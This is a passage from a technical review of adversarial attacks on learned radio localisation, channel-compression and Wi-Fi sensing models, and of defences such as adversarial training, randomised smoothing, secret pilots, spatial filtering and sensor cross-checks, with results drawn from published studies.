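False messages can have more direct effects than a slow link. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated vehicles that adjust their speed to messages from other vehicles, some of which an attacker had manipulated. In one case, a vehicle accelerated from 0.57 metres per second and hit the stationary sender at 6.57 metres per second. The attacker manipulated the content of messages, so the simulation doesn't show what manipulated channel measurements would do.

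It does show why counting collisions can mislead. When the researchers combined several attacks, the total number of collisions was the same as without an attack, but seven of those collisions were linked to manipulated messages. A study of attacked robots would therefore have to count collisions and also trace each false input to the command it caused.

### Nuisance, lost service and physical danger

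The same false position can cause a nuisance, a loss of service or physical danger, depending on what the machine uses it for. A nuisance is a detour or an unnecessary stop that soon ends. Service is lost when the machine can't continue its task. Physical danger arises when the machine moves into a person or an obstacle, or fails to stop.

| Study | False input | Type of test | Physical result | Kind of harm |
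|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DLoc | Radio channel | Trace-driven | No robot tested | Unknown |
| Shor and colleagues | Sound | Simulated | No flight tested | Unknown |
| He and colleagues | Satellite position and control inputs | Simulated, and an indoor drone | Drone left its planned path | Lost service, possibly danger |
| Palanca and colleagues | Arrival times on the network | Laboratory hardware | Motor stopped | Nuisance or lost service |
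| Palanca and colleagues | Arrival times on the network | Laboratory hardware | Motor restarted with a tag nearby | Danger |
| Shen and colleagues | Satellite position | Simulated driving | Car hit a barrier or sign | Danger |

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) distinguishes unnecessary stops from missed ones in a simulated driving test, where an attacker falsifies the positions of other vehicles in data that cars share. Falsely shifting a vehicle's reported position into the victim's lane caused unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 roads and cut the victim's speed by an average of 52 per cent within a second. A similar stop in a warehouse might only delay a delivery, but a car that brakes this hard on a clear road could be hit from behind.

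When the attacker instead used false data to place a stopped vehicle outside the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, it was still moving at 22 kilometres per hour a tenth of a second before a collision. Neither result gives a failure rate for radio-guided robots, since the false data described other vehicles, not the victim's own position.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) reports the most extreme outcome, in which false satellite positions could make a drone with learned obstacle avoidance turn back and collide. The study also gives the attacker the most freedom, with no limits on the inputs they could give the navigation system. An attacker who has to mislead a localisation network by transmitting through a real room wouldn't have that freedom.

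An attacker can block a position estimate more easily than fake a convincing one. *UWBAD* (2024) showed over the air that selective jamming could disable ranging between a chosen iPhone and AirTag while other UWB devices kept working. Such an attack only delays a robot that stops when it loses its position, but it becomes dangerous if a safety zone is treated as clear of workers whenever no data arrives.

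Satellite spoofing has been recorded outside the laboratory. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting the systems of 1,311 civilian vessels. These events involved ordinary satellite receivers, and the figures don't show how many ships were in danger or had an accident.

The evidence on attacks against learned Wi-Fi and cellular localisation consists of researchers' own experiments, which can't show whether anyone has used such an attack in practice. An operator could also have mistaken an attack for an ordinary failure and never investigated it.

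## Defences inside the model

An operator who can't tell an attack from an ordinary failure may want a model that tolerates both. One approach is to change the neural network or the processing of its input, without changing the radio signal. A defender can retrain the network on manipulated measurements, average its outputs over noisy copies of each measurement, or try to clean each measurement before it enters the network.

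### Adversarial training for radio signals

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training process. If $f_\theta$ is a model with weights $\theta$, training looks for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds a perturbation that maximises the current model's error. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly despite the perturbation. In practice, the defender computes perturbations for each batch of examples with a few gradient steps, updates the weights, and computes new perturbations for the changed model.

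This formula lets the attacker see each input $x$ and change every number in it. A radio attacker usually knows their own channel $A$ but not the victim's channel $H$ or the random phase and delay $\tau$. In the notation used for RAFA, the objective for such an attacker is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_A\Big[\max_{|v_k|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb E_{H,\tau}\, L\big(M_\theta(P(H+T_{A,\tau}(v))),\,y\big)\Big].$$

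The attacker chooses $v$ after learning $A$ but can't react to $H$ or $\tau$, so the maximisation goes inside the average over $A$ and outside the average over $H$ and $\tau$. The calculation must also include the preprocessing $P$, because $P$ can remove some perturbations and enlarge others.

An inner attack that is too strong wastes some of the model's capacity and usually lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. For example, a training attack that sets all 224 complex inputs from four antennas independently prepares the model for changes that a single-antenna attacker, who controls only 56 values, cannot produce. Leaving out something the attacker can do is worse, because the model never learns to resist it. A network trained only against added signals may still fail when the device being located multiplies its own pilot, as in FooLoc.

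### Retraining FIRE

Liu and colleagues retrained their version of FIRE against the inner loop of RAFA. For each batch they computed five random attacks, each capped at 10 per cent of the average channel amplitude, and applied each to the whole batch. These attacks are stronger than RAFA's universal perturbations because they are fitted to the measurements in the batch.

They then tested the network at a cap of 30 per cent. The attack lowered the original network's channel SNR from 17.79 to 10.16 decibels, while the retrained network had 14.09 under attack, so retraining recovered about half of the lost decibels. The prediction error under attack fell from 9.6 to 3.9 per cent of the channel's energy, compared with 1.7 per cent for the original network without an attack. The paper also describes the result as 38.6 per cent higher SNR, but a percentage of a decibel value has no clear physical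 meaning.

The test of the defence was probably also a simulation, because the original network's drop of 7.63 decibels is close to the 7.77 decibels in the study's simulated comparison at the same cap. Liu and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the perturbation for the retrained network, but they write that retraining reduces RAFA's ability to find successful attacks, which suggests that they did. They give no channel SNR for the retrained network without an attack, so it is unknown whether retraining reduces performance in normal operation.

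Training time rose from about 5 to about 125 minutes. That is acceptable for a network trained once, but a base station whose network has to be retrained after building work changes its surroundings would need the longer training each time. Liu and colleagues expect further tuning to shorten it.

### Why a fixed attack overstates protection

Suppose an attacker has found the most damaging perturbation $v_0$ for an undefended model. A defender retrains the model to $f_{\text{def}}$ and tests it with the same $v_0$. By the definition of a maximum,

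$$\max_{v}\; L(f_{\text{def}},\,v)\;\ge\; L(f_{\text{def}},\,v_0).$$

A perturbation designed against the original model can never damage the retrained model more than the best new perturbation can. It will usually do less damage, because retraining changes which perturbations the model is most vulnerable to. A test with a fixed attack therefore gives an upper limit on the protection. An adaptive attack, redesigned against the defended model, gives a lower and more realistic figure, though even that may be too high if the attacker's optimisation gets stuck before finding the strongest perturbation.

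Researchers who try to adapt their attacks to a defence can still miss attacks that defeat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had tried adaptive attacks. Those defences were not designed for radio, but the inequality above holds for any model.

### Training against a changing attacker

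Zhai and colleagues measured this difference for CSI compression. Their defence keeps the generator that produces the injected signal in the training loop. For every batch, the generator takes two steps that increase the reconstruction error, and the compression network then takes one step that reduces

$$\lambda R_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{attacked}},$$

where the two terms are the average errors without and with an attack. The weight $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. The phone's channel estimator stays fixed, so the network has to learn to extract a useful channel from a contaminated estimate.

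The two-bit quantiser in the middle has no useful gradient, as with the rounding steps that RAFA had to smooth over. Zhai and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which rounds the numbers when computing the error but treats the quantiser as if it passed them on unchanged when computing the gradient.

In the simulated case with a strong direct path and a PSR of −4 decibels at the transmitters, the original attack caused an NMSE of 0.84 decibels on the undefended network and −3.55 on the defended one, an improvement of 4.39 decibels. When the researchers reoptimised the generator against the defended network, the NMSE rose to −2.31 decibels and the improvement shrank to 3.15. A fixed pattern optimised by gradient steps was slightly more damaging, with an NMSE of −2.06 decibels. If each network is judged by the more damaging of the two attacks, the improvement is 2.90 decibels,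 about a third less than with the original attack.

The table gives the results for all six conditions, each tested against a reoptimised generator. The error is a percentage of the channel's energy, and the rate is for a single beam, in bits per second per hertz. The undefended network's rate was 3.290 without an attack.

| Attacker's path to the phone | PSR (dB) | Error, undefended (%) | Error, defended (%) | Rate, undefended | Rate, defended |
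|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path 10 dB stronger than scattered paths | −4 | 121 | 59 | 2.429 | 2.586 |
| Direct path 10 dB stronger | 0 | 291 | 137 | 1.684 | 2.251 |
| Direct path 4 dB stronger | −4 | 96 | 53 | 2.527 | 2.555 |
| Direct path 4 dB stronger | 0 | 243 | 101 | 1.822 | 2.294 |
| No direct path | −4 | 14.5 | 8.3 | 3.217 | 3.293 |
| No direct path | 0 | 22.3 | 12.1 | 3.144 | 3.244 |

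These are reductions of 2.40 to 3.79 decibels in NMSE. They come from three training runs per condition, and some results vary widely between runs. In the second row, the undefended error has a standard deviation of 188 percentage points.

Zhai and colleagues trained a separate network for each row using the attacker's true channel statistics and power, which a real operator would not know. They didn't test a defended network against an attacker with a different power or kind of path.

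### A smaller error with much the same beam

The defence reduces the reconstruction error much more than it improves the beam. In the first row of the table, the error falls by half, but the network regains only 18 per cent of the lost data rate. In the third row it regains 4 per cent. At the higher attack power with a direct path, it regains about a third.

A network can reduce its squared error by returning a weaker channel estimate when the channel is uncertain. Suppose the true channel to two antennas is $(1, 0)$ and the attacked network returns $(1, 1)$. The error then has as much energy as the channel itself. If a retrained network returns $(0.5, 0.5)$, the error energy halves, a drop of 3 decibels, but the base station aims the same beam.

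The results for different values of $\lambda$ suggest that something like this happened. With a strong direct path and a PSR of 0 decibels, training only on attacked inputs ($\lambda=0$) gave an NMSE of −0.72 decibels under attack, better than the 1.31 decibels from mixed training ($\lambda=0.5$). Yet mixed training gave the higher data rate, 2.266 compared with 1.871. If a base station uses only the direction of the channel, it would make sense to train the network on direction or data rate instead of squared error.

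Mixed training also protects normal operation. Zhai and colleagues compared networks at a PSR of −4 decibels after giving each the same amount of further training. The table shows each network's NMSE in decibels.

| Further training | NMSE, no attack | NMSE, reoptimised generator |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs only | −12.28 | 2.46 |
| Clean inputs and a fixed attack | Not given in figures | 1.15 |
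| Clean inputs and Gaussian noise | Not given in figures | 2.32 |
| Changing attack only ($\lambda=0$) | −7.33 | −2.11 |
| Clean inputs and changing attack ($\lambda=0.5$) | −10.29 | −2.25 |

The mixed defence reduced accuracy on clean signals by 2 decibels here, but by at most 0.11 decibels when there was no direct path. Gaussian noise gave almost no protection, and training against a fixed attack gave about a quarter of the improvement of training against a changing one. A network can learn to cancel one known pattern without becoming more robust in general.

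Further training on clean inputs made the undefended network in the earlier comparison more accurate on those inputs but more vulnerable to attack. Its NMSE fell from −10.83 to −12.28 decibels without an attack, but rose from 0.84 to 2.46 decibels under attack.

### Localisation networks

Huang and colleagues trained their off-device positioning networks on random perturbations, which take much less computation to produce than optimised ones. For every training example, they drew a random sequence of artificial echoes and applied it to the recorded channel. They then ran the white-box attack on the retrained networks, so the attacker adapted to the defence. In the trace-driven tests, retraining reduced errors under attack, both outdoors and in the lab, but increased them when the phone sent its normal signal. The study reports these results only as curves.

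Training on random signals worked here but not for CSI compression, probably because random signals were close to the worst case only here. In the lab, random echoes did almost as much damage as optimised ones. The optimised pilots against CSI compression were far more harmful than noise, so training on noise did little to prepare the network for them.

A more robust network also reduces privacy for phone users who want to hide their position. Huang and colleagues suggest that better training might avoid the loss of accuracy on normal signals, but leave this for later work.

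CALLOC, which Gufran and Pasricha proposed in 2023, trains a localisation network on signal-strength fingerprints in a sequence of lessons. The early lessons contain little or no manipulation and the later ones contain more, so the network learns how fingerprints correspond to locations before it is trained on strong attacks. A network trained on strong attacks from the start may never learn to locate anything accurately.

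In digital tests across several buildings and phones, CALLOC had a mean error up to 6.03 times lower than other localisation systems and a worst-case error up to 4.6 times lower. The systems differ in architecture as well as training, so these ratios don't isolate the benefit of CALLOC's training. They also can't show how CALLOC would perform against perturbations designed to get around that training.

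### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because someone may later find a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing does guarantee it for classifiers, but only against perturbations up to a limited size. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and returns the label that the network outputs most often.

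If the network gives label A to 90 per cent of the noisy copies, a small change to the input can't reverse the vote. The clouds of noisy copies around the original and the changed input overlap almost completely, so the network must treat most of both clouds alike. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The vote stays the same for every change whose length is below

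$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$,

$$r = 0.125\,(1.28+1.28) \approx 0.32 .$$

This certificate holds for any attack within the radius, including new attacks and those adapted to the defence. The defender estimates the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so even with cautious bounds there is a small chance, chosen by the defender, that the certificate is wrong. The certificate also guarantees only that an attack won't change the label, which may already be wrong.

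For radio measurements, the radius can be very small. It limits the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A Wi-Fi packet with 1,008 real values of typical size 1 has a length of about 32, so a radius of 0.32 covers changes of up to 1 per cent in amplitude, or −40 decibels in power. RAFA's perturbation was stronger, reaching FIRE at about −13 decibels. More noise would extend the radius, but it would also hide the signal the model needs.

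### Certified and measured results for Wi-Fi sensing

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing on five neural-network designs, using CSI from the NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench datasets. They trained both defences for perturbations with 1 per cent of the CSI's power and tested them against a white-box digital attack with 10 per cent of that power. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

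| Defence and measure | NTU-Fi, activities | NTU-Fi, people | CSI-Bench, activities | CSI-Bench, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no attack | 95.2 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training, attacked | 36.3 | 99.9 | 9.0 | 98.5 |
| Smoothing, no attack | 93.7 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 99.6 |
| Smoothing, attacked | 28.6 | 97.8 | 22.5 | 99.8 |
| Smoothing, certified | 82.1 | 82.5 | 39.1 | 86.1 |

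Activity recognition remained easy to attack. On CSI-Bench, which has five activities, accuracy under attack was below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, even after adversarial training. On NTU-Fi, standard deviations of about 41 points mean that some network designs held up well and others failed almost completely.

The reported accuracy for recognising people is higher under attack (99.9 per cent) than without an attack (95.8 per cent), which can't happen if both figures count correct answers over the same samples. The attacks were targeted, so the figure under attack may instead count how often the attacker failed to produce the chosen label. Even against undefended networks, these attacks at the same power succeeded on average in only 11.4 per cent of cases on NTU-Fi and 1.4 per cent on CSI-Bench.

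It is hard to tell how much either defence helped activity recognition, because the researchers don't report undefended accuracy under exactly the same attack. Attacks at this power succeeded against undefended networks in about 59 per cent of cases on both datasets, but that average includes the weaker attacks with physical constraints. The attack on defended networks also had twice as many steps and restarts.

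The certified accuracy of 82.1 per cent on NTU-Fi is a guaranteed minimum only for changes much smaller than those in the attack, under which accuracy was 28.6 per cent. The average certified radius was 0.59. An NTU-Fi sample has 85,500 values, so if their typical size is 1, the sample's length as a vector is about 292 and the attack's is about 92, more than 150 times the radius. The exact ratio depends on how the researchers scaled the data when they added noise, but a certificate for such small changes is little evidence of how well the model resists the attack they ran.

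Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing gives the strongest overall security, largely because of its certificate. Under attack, smoothing did better than adversarial training on one activity dataset and worse on the other. They don't say whether their attack averaged its gradients over the smoothing noise. An attacker who adapts to smoothing has to do this, since the gradient at a single noisy copy can point in an unhelpful direction.

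Smoothing can also be too slow for a small device. The researchers estimate that, on edge hardware, their smallest convolutional network takes 446 milliseconds to process an NTU-Fi activity sample once, while a perceptron takes 1.12 milliseconds. If it processed 1,000 noisy copies one at a time, the convolutional network would need more than seven minutes to recognise a fall. The perceptron would need about a second but uses more than three times as much memory.

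### Positions and moved furniture

A useful certificate for a position estimate has to limit the error in metres. The certificate above depends on a winning label and a runner-up, which a position estimate doesn't have. Dividing the floor into cells and certifying the cell would be a poor substitute, because an estimate near a boundary can change cells by moving a centimetre.

Median smoothing, which Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) used for object detection in *Detection as Regression*, offers one way to do this. The defender again adds noise to many copies, but takes the median of each coordinate. Let $q_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy estimates fall. For any change $\delta$ no longer than $\varepsilon$,

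$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\; q_{1/2}(x+\delta)\;\le\; q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the median stays between the 34th and 66th percentiles of the original estimates. If the estimates of a robot's east–west coordinate under noise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, an attacker within the limit can shift the median by at most 40 centimetres. The same calculation applies to the north–south coordinate. The guarantee is weaker for a network whose estimates vary more under noise.

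Moved furniture falls outside both certificates because it can change the measurement by far more than the radius. Suppose a cabinet reflects a signal with 30 per cent of the channel's amplitude, and moving it a few centimetres reverses the phase of that reflection. Each of the 224 complex values from four antennas and 56 subcarriers then changes by 0.6, so the total change has a length of $0.6\sqrt{224}$, or about 9, compared with a radius of 0.32.

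Adding enough noise to cover a change of 9 would hide the fingerprint the model uses. Training on measurements from many furniture arrangements is more promising because it teaches the model which changes leave the position the same. But it provides no certificate, and an attacker could search for an arrangement the training missed.

### Distillation for beam prediction

Defensive distillation trains a second network to copy the first. In its original form for classifiers, the first network's scores $z_i$ become probabilities

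$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

with a high temperature $T$ that makes the probabilities more even. For example, scores of 4 and 2 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at $T=1$, but 0.52 and 0.48 at $T=20$. The second network learns to reproduce these soft probabilities at the same temperature. In use, the temperature goes back to 1. The network's scores are then so far apart that small input changes barely affect the probabilities, and the gradient almost vanishes.

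A tiny gradient makes a standard attack fail but doesn't make the network's decision harder to change. Distillation reduced the success rate of earlier, fixed attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adapted their attacks to target the scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and these attacks succeeded every time.

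Kuzlu and colleagues applied distillation and adversarial training to a millimetre-wave beam predictor and report that both defended it effectively against four digital attacks. All four are standard attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, and none was designed to get around distillation. The predictor also returns several continuous values instead of class probabilities, so the temperature argument doesn't directly apply. A second network might give a smoother version of the first one's predictions, but this would need to be tested with an attack designed for it.

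Kuzlu and colleagues warn that adversarial training is slow because it has to include every type of attack and its different settings. But training on a strong iterative attack usually also protects against weaker one-step attacks with the same limit on the size of the change. For radio, it is more important to cover the different ways an attacker can change the signal.

### Denoising and filtering the input

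A denoising autoencoder tries to restore the original input before the main model reads it. It learns a function $d$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E\,\|d(x+\delta)-x\|^2$$

over pairs of clean and perturbed inputs. The main model needs no retraining and simply computes $f(d(x+\delta))$. Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this to protect power allocation in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO Using Denoising Autoencoders*. In digital tests, it reduced the effect of several attacks and kept the allocation accurate without one.

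Power allocation from positions is an unusual task for a denoiser. Images and radio channels have internal structure that helps a denoiser recognise what doesn't belong. But if users can stand anywhere in a cell, a user shifted by 28 centimetres is still at a plausible position, and nothing in the coordinates shows the shift. The autoencoder may instead learn how the training attacks shift users and reverse those shifts. An attacker who knew this could compute the gradient through $d$ and $f$ together and choose shifts that the autoencoder doesn't reverse.

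The autoencoder in SAFELOC, which checks fingerprints on users' phones, can at least use correlations between access points. It is also unclear whether this defence would withstand an attacker who optimises against both the reconstruction and the localiser.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler filter. It finds the directions in which clean measurements vary most, keeps a few of them and discards the rest. If a filter keeps 50 of 1,008 directions, random noise spread evenly over all of them loses 95 per cent of its power. An adaptive attacker loses much less. If the columns of $V$ are the kept directions, the attacker replaces the gradient $g$ with

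$$VV^{\mathsf T}g,$$

which lies entirely within them and passes through the filter unchanged. The filter still limits the attacker to 50 directions, so it may rule out the most damaging perturbations. But those 50 are the directions that carry most of the information about the person's movement, and the classifier has to be sensitive to at least some of them.

Filtering is also limited against GRAW, which multiplies the genuine channel, as FooLoc does. The resulting change across the receiving antennas points in the same direction as the channel, so a filter that preserves the channel also preserves the change. However, GRAW varies its changes between subcarriers and over time, and a filter could remove the parts that no natural movement produces.

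The version of GRAW that Kim and colleagues built also does not account for the target's defences. A classifier that withstood it through filtering or adversarial training might therefore still fail against a router whose owner knew about the defence. The owner could add the same filter to the surrogate model, or retrain the surrogate adversarially, before generating the examples that GRAW learns to imitate.

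## Defences in the radio signal and the wider system

Retraining and filtering deal with a manipulated signal after it has entered the measurement. A defender can act earlier by making the pilot harder to exploit or removing the intruder's signal at the antennas. The defender can also check the model's output before a machine acts on it.

### What a secret pilot prevents

If the pilot is public, an attacker knows what the receiver will divide the received signal by. Repeating the pilot also lets the attacker prepare one signal and use it against many packets.

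Suppose the transmitter and receiver share a key, and use it to give the pilot on each subcarrier a fresh phase $\theta_k$. If the pilot has an amplitude of 1, the attacker's contribution to the channel estimate becomes

$$\frac{A_k V_k}{X_k} = A_k V_k\, e^{-j\theta_k}.$$

The attacker controls the power of this term but not its phase. For example, an attacker who tries to add 0.1 to two neighbouring subcarriers will instead add 0.1 to one and subtract 0.1 from the other if their pilots are $+1$ and $-1$. The optimised perturbation therefore becomes random interference of the same power.

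Random interference can still do a lot of damage. In the simulated pilot injection against CSI compression, aimed Gaussian noise did a little over half as much damage, measured in decibels, as the optimised pattern. A secret pilot that made the optimised pattern no more damaging than aimed noise would therefore remove a little under half of that damage.

The secret also has to keep changing, since an attacker could record a repeated pilot and replay it. Sharing the key is harder when many devices use the same pilot. A base station's downlink pilots may serve every phone in a cell, so any phone's owner could have access to the secret.

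A secret pilot does not protect against a malicious transmitter, which has the key and can multiply the correct pilot by arbitrary factors, as in FooLoc. It also does not protect against moved objects or reflecting surfaces, because they alter the genuine pilot on its way to the receiver.

### Secure training fields in Wi-Fi

IEEE finalised 802.11az, a Wi-Fi amendment with secret pilots for measuring distance, in 2023. Two devices exchange messages and record when each one leaves and arrives. If the first message leaves at $t_1$ and arrives at $t_2$, and the reply leaves at $t_3$ and arrives at $t_4$, the distance is

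$$d = \frac{c}{2}\big[(t_4-t_1)-(t_3-t_2)\big].$$

An attacker who makes one message appear to arrive 10 nanoseconds early shortens the distance by 1.5 metres.

In the secure mode, the devices derive the training field from a shared key and a counter that increases with every measurement. Each active subcarrier carries one of 64 pseudorandom combinations of amplitude and phase. A 20-megahertz signal has 122 active subcarriers, so the field contains $122\times 6 = 732$ unpredictable bits. The usual guard interval is a copy of the end of the symbol, which would let an attacker learn that part in advance, so the standard replaces it with silence.

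The varying pilot amplitudes make channel estimation more sensitive to interference, because dividing by a weak pilot magnifies any interference on that subcarrier. The strongest of the 64 values has seven times the amplitude of the weakest. Averaged over all 64, simple division leaves about 2.7 times as much interference power in the channel estimate as it would with constant-amplitude pilots of the same average power. A better estimator could give the weak subcarriers less weight.

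In *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today*, Antonijević, Etzlinger and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who hears the start of a secure training symbol and tries to predict the rest. Even after hearing 80 per cent of the symbol, the attacker could not reliably recover the values on the subcarriers. In a second simulation, the attacker replaced the rest of the symbol with a copy sent early, which shortened the measured distance substantially. They conclude that an attacker can succeed without knowing the whole sequence. But the attacker in the second simulation must predict the missing part accurately, and the first simulation suggests that this is possible for a very short stretch at most.

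An access point configured to accept both secure and ordinary ranging has a more practical weakness. An attacker can block the secure request and forge an ordinary one, so that the devices use public training fields. Requiring the secure mode prevents this, but an attacker can still stop the measurement by disrupting a few messages.

The key may also be poorly protected. On a network with WPA2-Personal, the common shared-password scheme, anyone who knows the password and records a device connecting can compute its keys and generate valid training fields. WPA3-Personal prevents this, but someone with the password can still set up a counterfeit access point. A device that connects to it will run the secure distance measurement with the counterfeit instead of the real access point.

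Few products offer the secure mode. Antonijević and colleagues found only a few business access points advertised with it, and they found no secure ranging when they tested a Google Pixel 9a. A development board sold as fully compliant lacked the secure training fields, and its manufacturer said it had no plans to add them to that chipset. The fields also belong to special ranging packets that carry no data, so a model that takes its CSI from ordinary packets would still depend on public pilots.

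### Scrambled timestamps and Ghost Peak

UWB devices use a similar idea. In IEEE 802.15.4z, each ranging message can contain a scrambled timestamp sequence of 4,096 positive and negative pulses, which both devices generate from a shared 128-bit key. The receiver slides its own copy $g$ of the sequence along the received signal $s$ and computes their correlation at each time shift $t$:

$$C[t] = \sum_m g[m]\, s[m+t].$$

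A peak marks the time at which a copy of the message arrived. The strongest peak may come from a reflection, for example when the user's body blocks the direct path. The receiver therefore also searches for a weaker peak shortly before the strongest one and treats this earlier peak as the direct signal.

Ghost Peak exploits this search for weak early peaks. Suppose the genuine sequence produces a correlation of 4,096. An unrelated random sequence of the same strength typically produces about $\sqrt{4096}=64$, or 1.6 per cent of that. If the unrelated signal has ten times the amplitude, its correlation rises to 16 per cent of the genuine one, which a receiver might accept as a weak direct path. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know or guess the sequence.

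*Ghost Peak* (Leu, Camurati and colleagues, 2021) reports over-the-air tests of a 65-dollar device that attacked iPhones and AirTags, and iPhones measuring their distance to NXP and Qorvo chips. Between 1.9 and 4.3 per cent of the measured distances were too short, and the largest reductions ranged from 4.8 to 12.5 metres depending on the devices. Without an attack, the error was normally 10 to 20 centimetres.

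A success rate of 4 per cent is high for a lock. Leu and colleagues give one in $2^{20}$, about one in a million, as a typical false acceptance rate for access gates. At 4 per cent, an attacker would succeed about once every 25 measurements on average, but can't choose which measurement will be wrong or by exactly how much.

One proposed defence is for receivers to check the early and main copies of the signal separately and test whether both are consistent with the same channel. This would make receivers more complex, perhaps too complex for small battery-powered tags. Receivers could also search a shorter period before the main peak, which would limit how much an attacker could reduce the measured distance but make the system less reliable when a car key is in somebody's pocket.

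*Resilient Random Time-hopping Reply against Distance Attacks in UWB Ranging* (2024) proposes randomising the timing of devices' replies as a defence. In its simulations, the attack's success depended strongly on how closely the attacker's message lined up with the genuine one. Ghost Peak's attacker detects the first message and transmits over a later one, so unpredictable reply times would make the later message harder to hit. They would not change how the receiver treats a weak early peak if the attacker hits it anyway.

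### Filtering out the attacker's direction

Spatial filtering uses the differences between a receiver's antennas to remove an injected signal. With several antennas, the signals on subcarrier $k$ form a vector:

$$\mathbf y_k = \mathbf h_k X_k + \mathbf a_k V_k + \mathbf w_k .$$

Here $\mathbf h_k$ is the genuine device's channel to each antenna, and $\mathbf a_k$ the attacker's. An attacker with one antenna can choose $V_k$ but can't change the direction of $\mathbf a_k$. If the receiver knows that direction, it can remove everything that lies along it:

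$$\mathbf P_k = \mathbf I - \frac{\mathbf a_k \mathbf a_k^H}{\|\mathbf a_k\|^2}, \qquad \mathbf P_k\mathbf a_k V_k = 0 .$$

For example, if the attacker's channels to two antennas are $1$ and $j$, the receiver can multiply the first signal by $j$ and subtract it from the second. This cancels the attacker's signal, however strong it is, but leaves the receiver with one measurement instead of two. In general, the receiver loses one of its $N$ dimensions, or degrees of freedom.

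The filter also removes the part of the genuine channel that lies in the attacker's direction. If the attacker's channel is unrelated to the genuine one, this part contains on average $1/N$ of the genuine channel's energy, where $N$ is the number of antennas. With four antennas, the receiver would lose an average of a quarter of the signal power, or 1.25 decibels, which is often acceptable when receiving data.

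Losing a quarter of the channel is more serious for a model that needs the complete CSI. In the over-the-air test on FIRE, RAFA's perturbation had 4.7 per cent of the client's power. A filter that deleted a quarter of the channel to remove this perturbation would cause a larger error than it prevented, unless the network had learned to fill in the missing part. The filter could be worthwhile against the trace-driven attack on DLoc, where the perturbation had 51.8 per cent of the user's power.

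The receiver first has to find the attacker's direction. RAFA transmits continuously, so the receiver could measure it between packets. An attacker who transmits only during pilots is harder to isolate. Suppose the device sends two pilot symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the attacker sends $v_1$ and $v_2$. Ignoring noise, the receiver can combine the two received vectors so that the genuine channel cancels:

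$$\mathbf y_1x_2-\mathbf y_2x_1 = \mathbf a\,(v_1x_2-v_2x_1).$$

The result points in the attacker's direction, unless the attacker knows the pilots and sends each one multiplied by the same factor. The right-hand side is then zero, which leaves nothing to detect. If the pilots are secret, an attacker can do this only by luck, so secret pilots would also make spatial filtering more reliable.

An attacker with several antennas can add several directions, and the filter has to give up one dimension for each. A phone with one antenna has no dimension to spare, so it could not filter out the 32-antenna attack on CSI compression. The only defence Liu and colleagues tested against RAFA was retraining, so the case made here for spatial filtering against attacks on learned models is mathematical rather than experimental.

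### Comparing receivers

A system can check measurements from several access points against one another because they all have to fit one position. If two access points are 10 metres apart and report distances of 2 and 3 metres to the same device, at least one of the distances is wrong. An injected signal that affects one access point more than the others could cause such a contradiction.

Agreement between the directions estimated at different access points is limited evidence that a position is genuine, because a single attacker with a direct path to every access point can produce it. The injected signal reaches each access point from the attacker's direction, so the false directions meet at one plausible position. A better check would look for two consistent positions, which would suggest two transmitters.

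In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Learning-based Localization*, Mitchell, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested a way to exclude a suspicious sensor when a neural network locates a transmitter from signal strength. The server that collects the readings repeats the estimate with each sensor left out in turn. If leaving out any sensor moves the estimate by more than 50 metres, the server discards the sensor whose removal moves it most. A second version compares the network's full map of likely positions instead of the final estimate.

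The experiment used recordings from a 4-square-kilometre area, with false sensor reports added digitally. About 10 per cent of random false reports increased the error. Neither version of the check helped on its own, and both tended to make the attack succeed more often. Only a few sensors contributed much to most estimates, so the check often discarded a useful one.

The check worked better against a false report placed where it would do the most damage. In 20 test cases, both versions of the check reduced the error when the false report gave a strong signal, but results were mixed when it gave a weak one. A report of a strong signal from an unlikely place probably pulls the estimate towards that place, so removing the report has a clear effect.

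The method can fail when an attacker controls several sensors. If two false sensors support the same wrong position, leaving out either one may not move the estimate, because the other still supports that position. The server then keeps both. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this kind of coordinated attack.

Adversarial training did better in the same study. It reduced the median error by an average of 65 per cent under the strongest gradient attack when the attacker altered 10 to 50 per cent of the sensors, but made little difference when the attacker altered all of them.

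### Checks over time and slow drift

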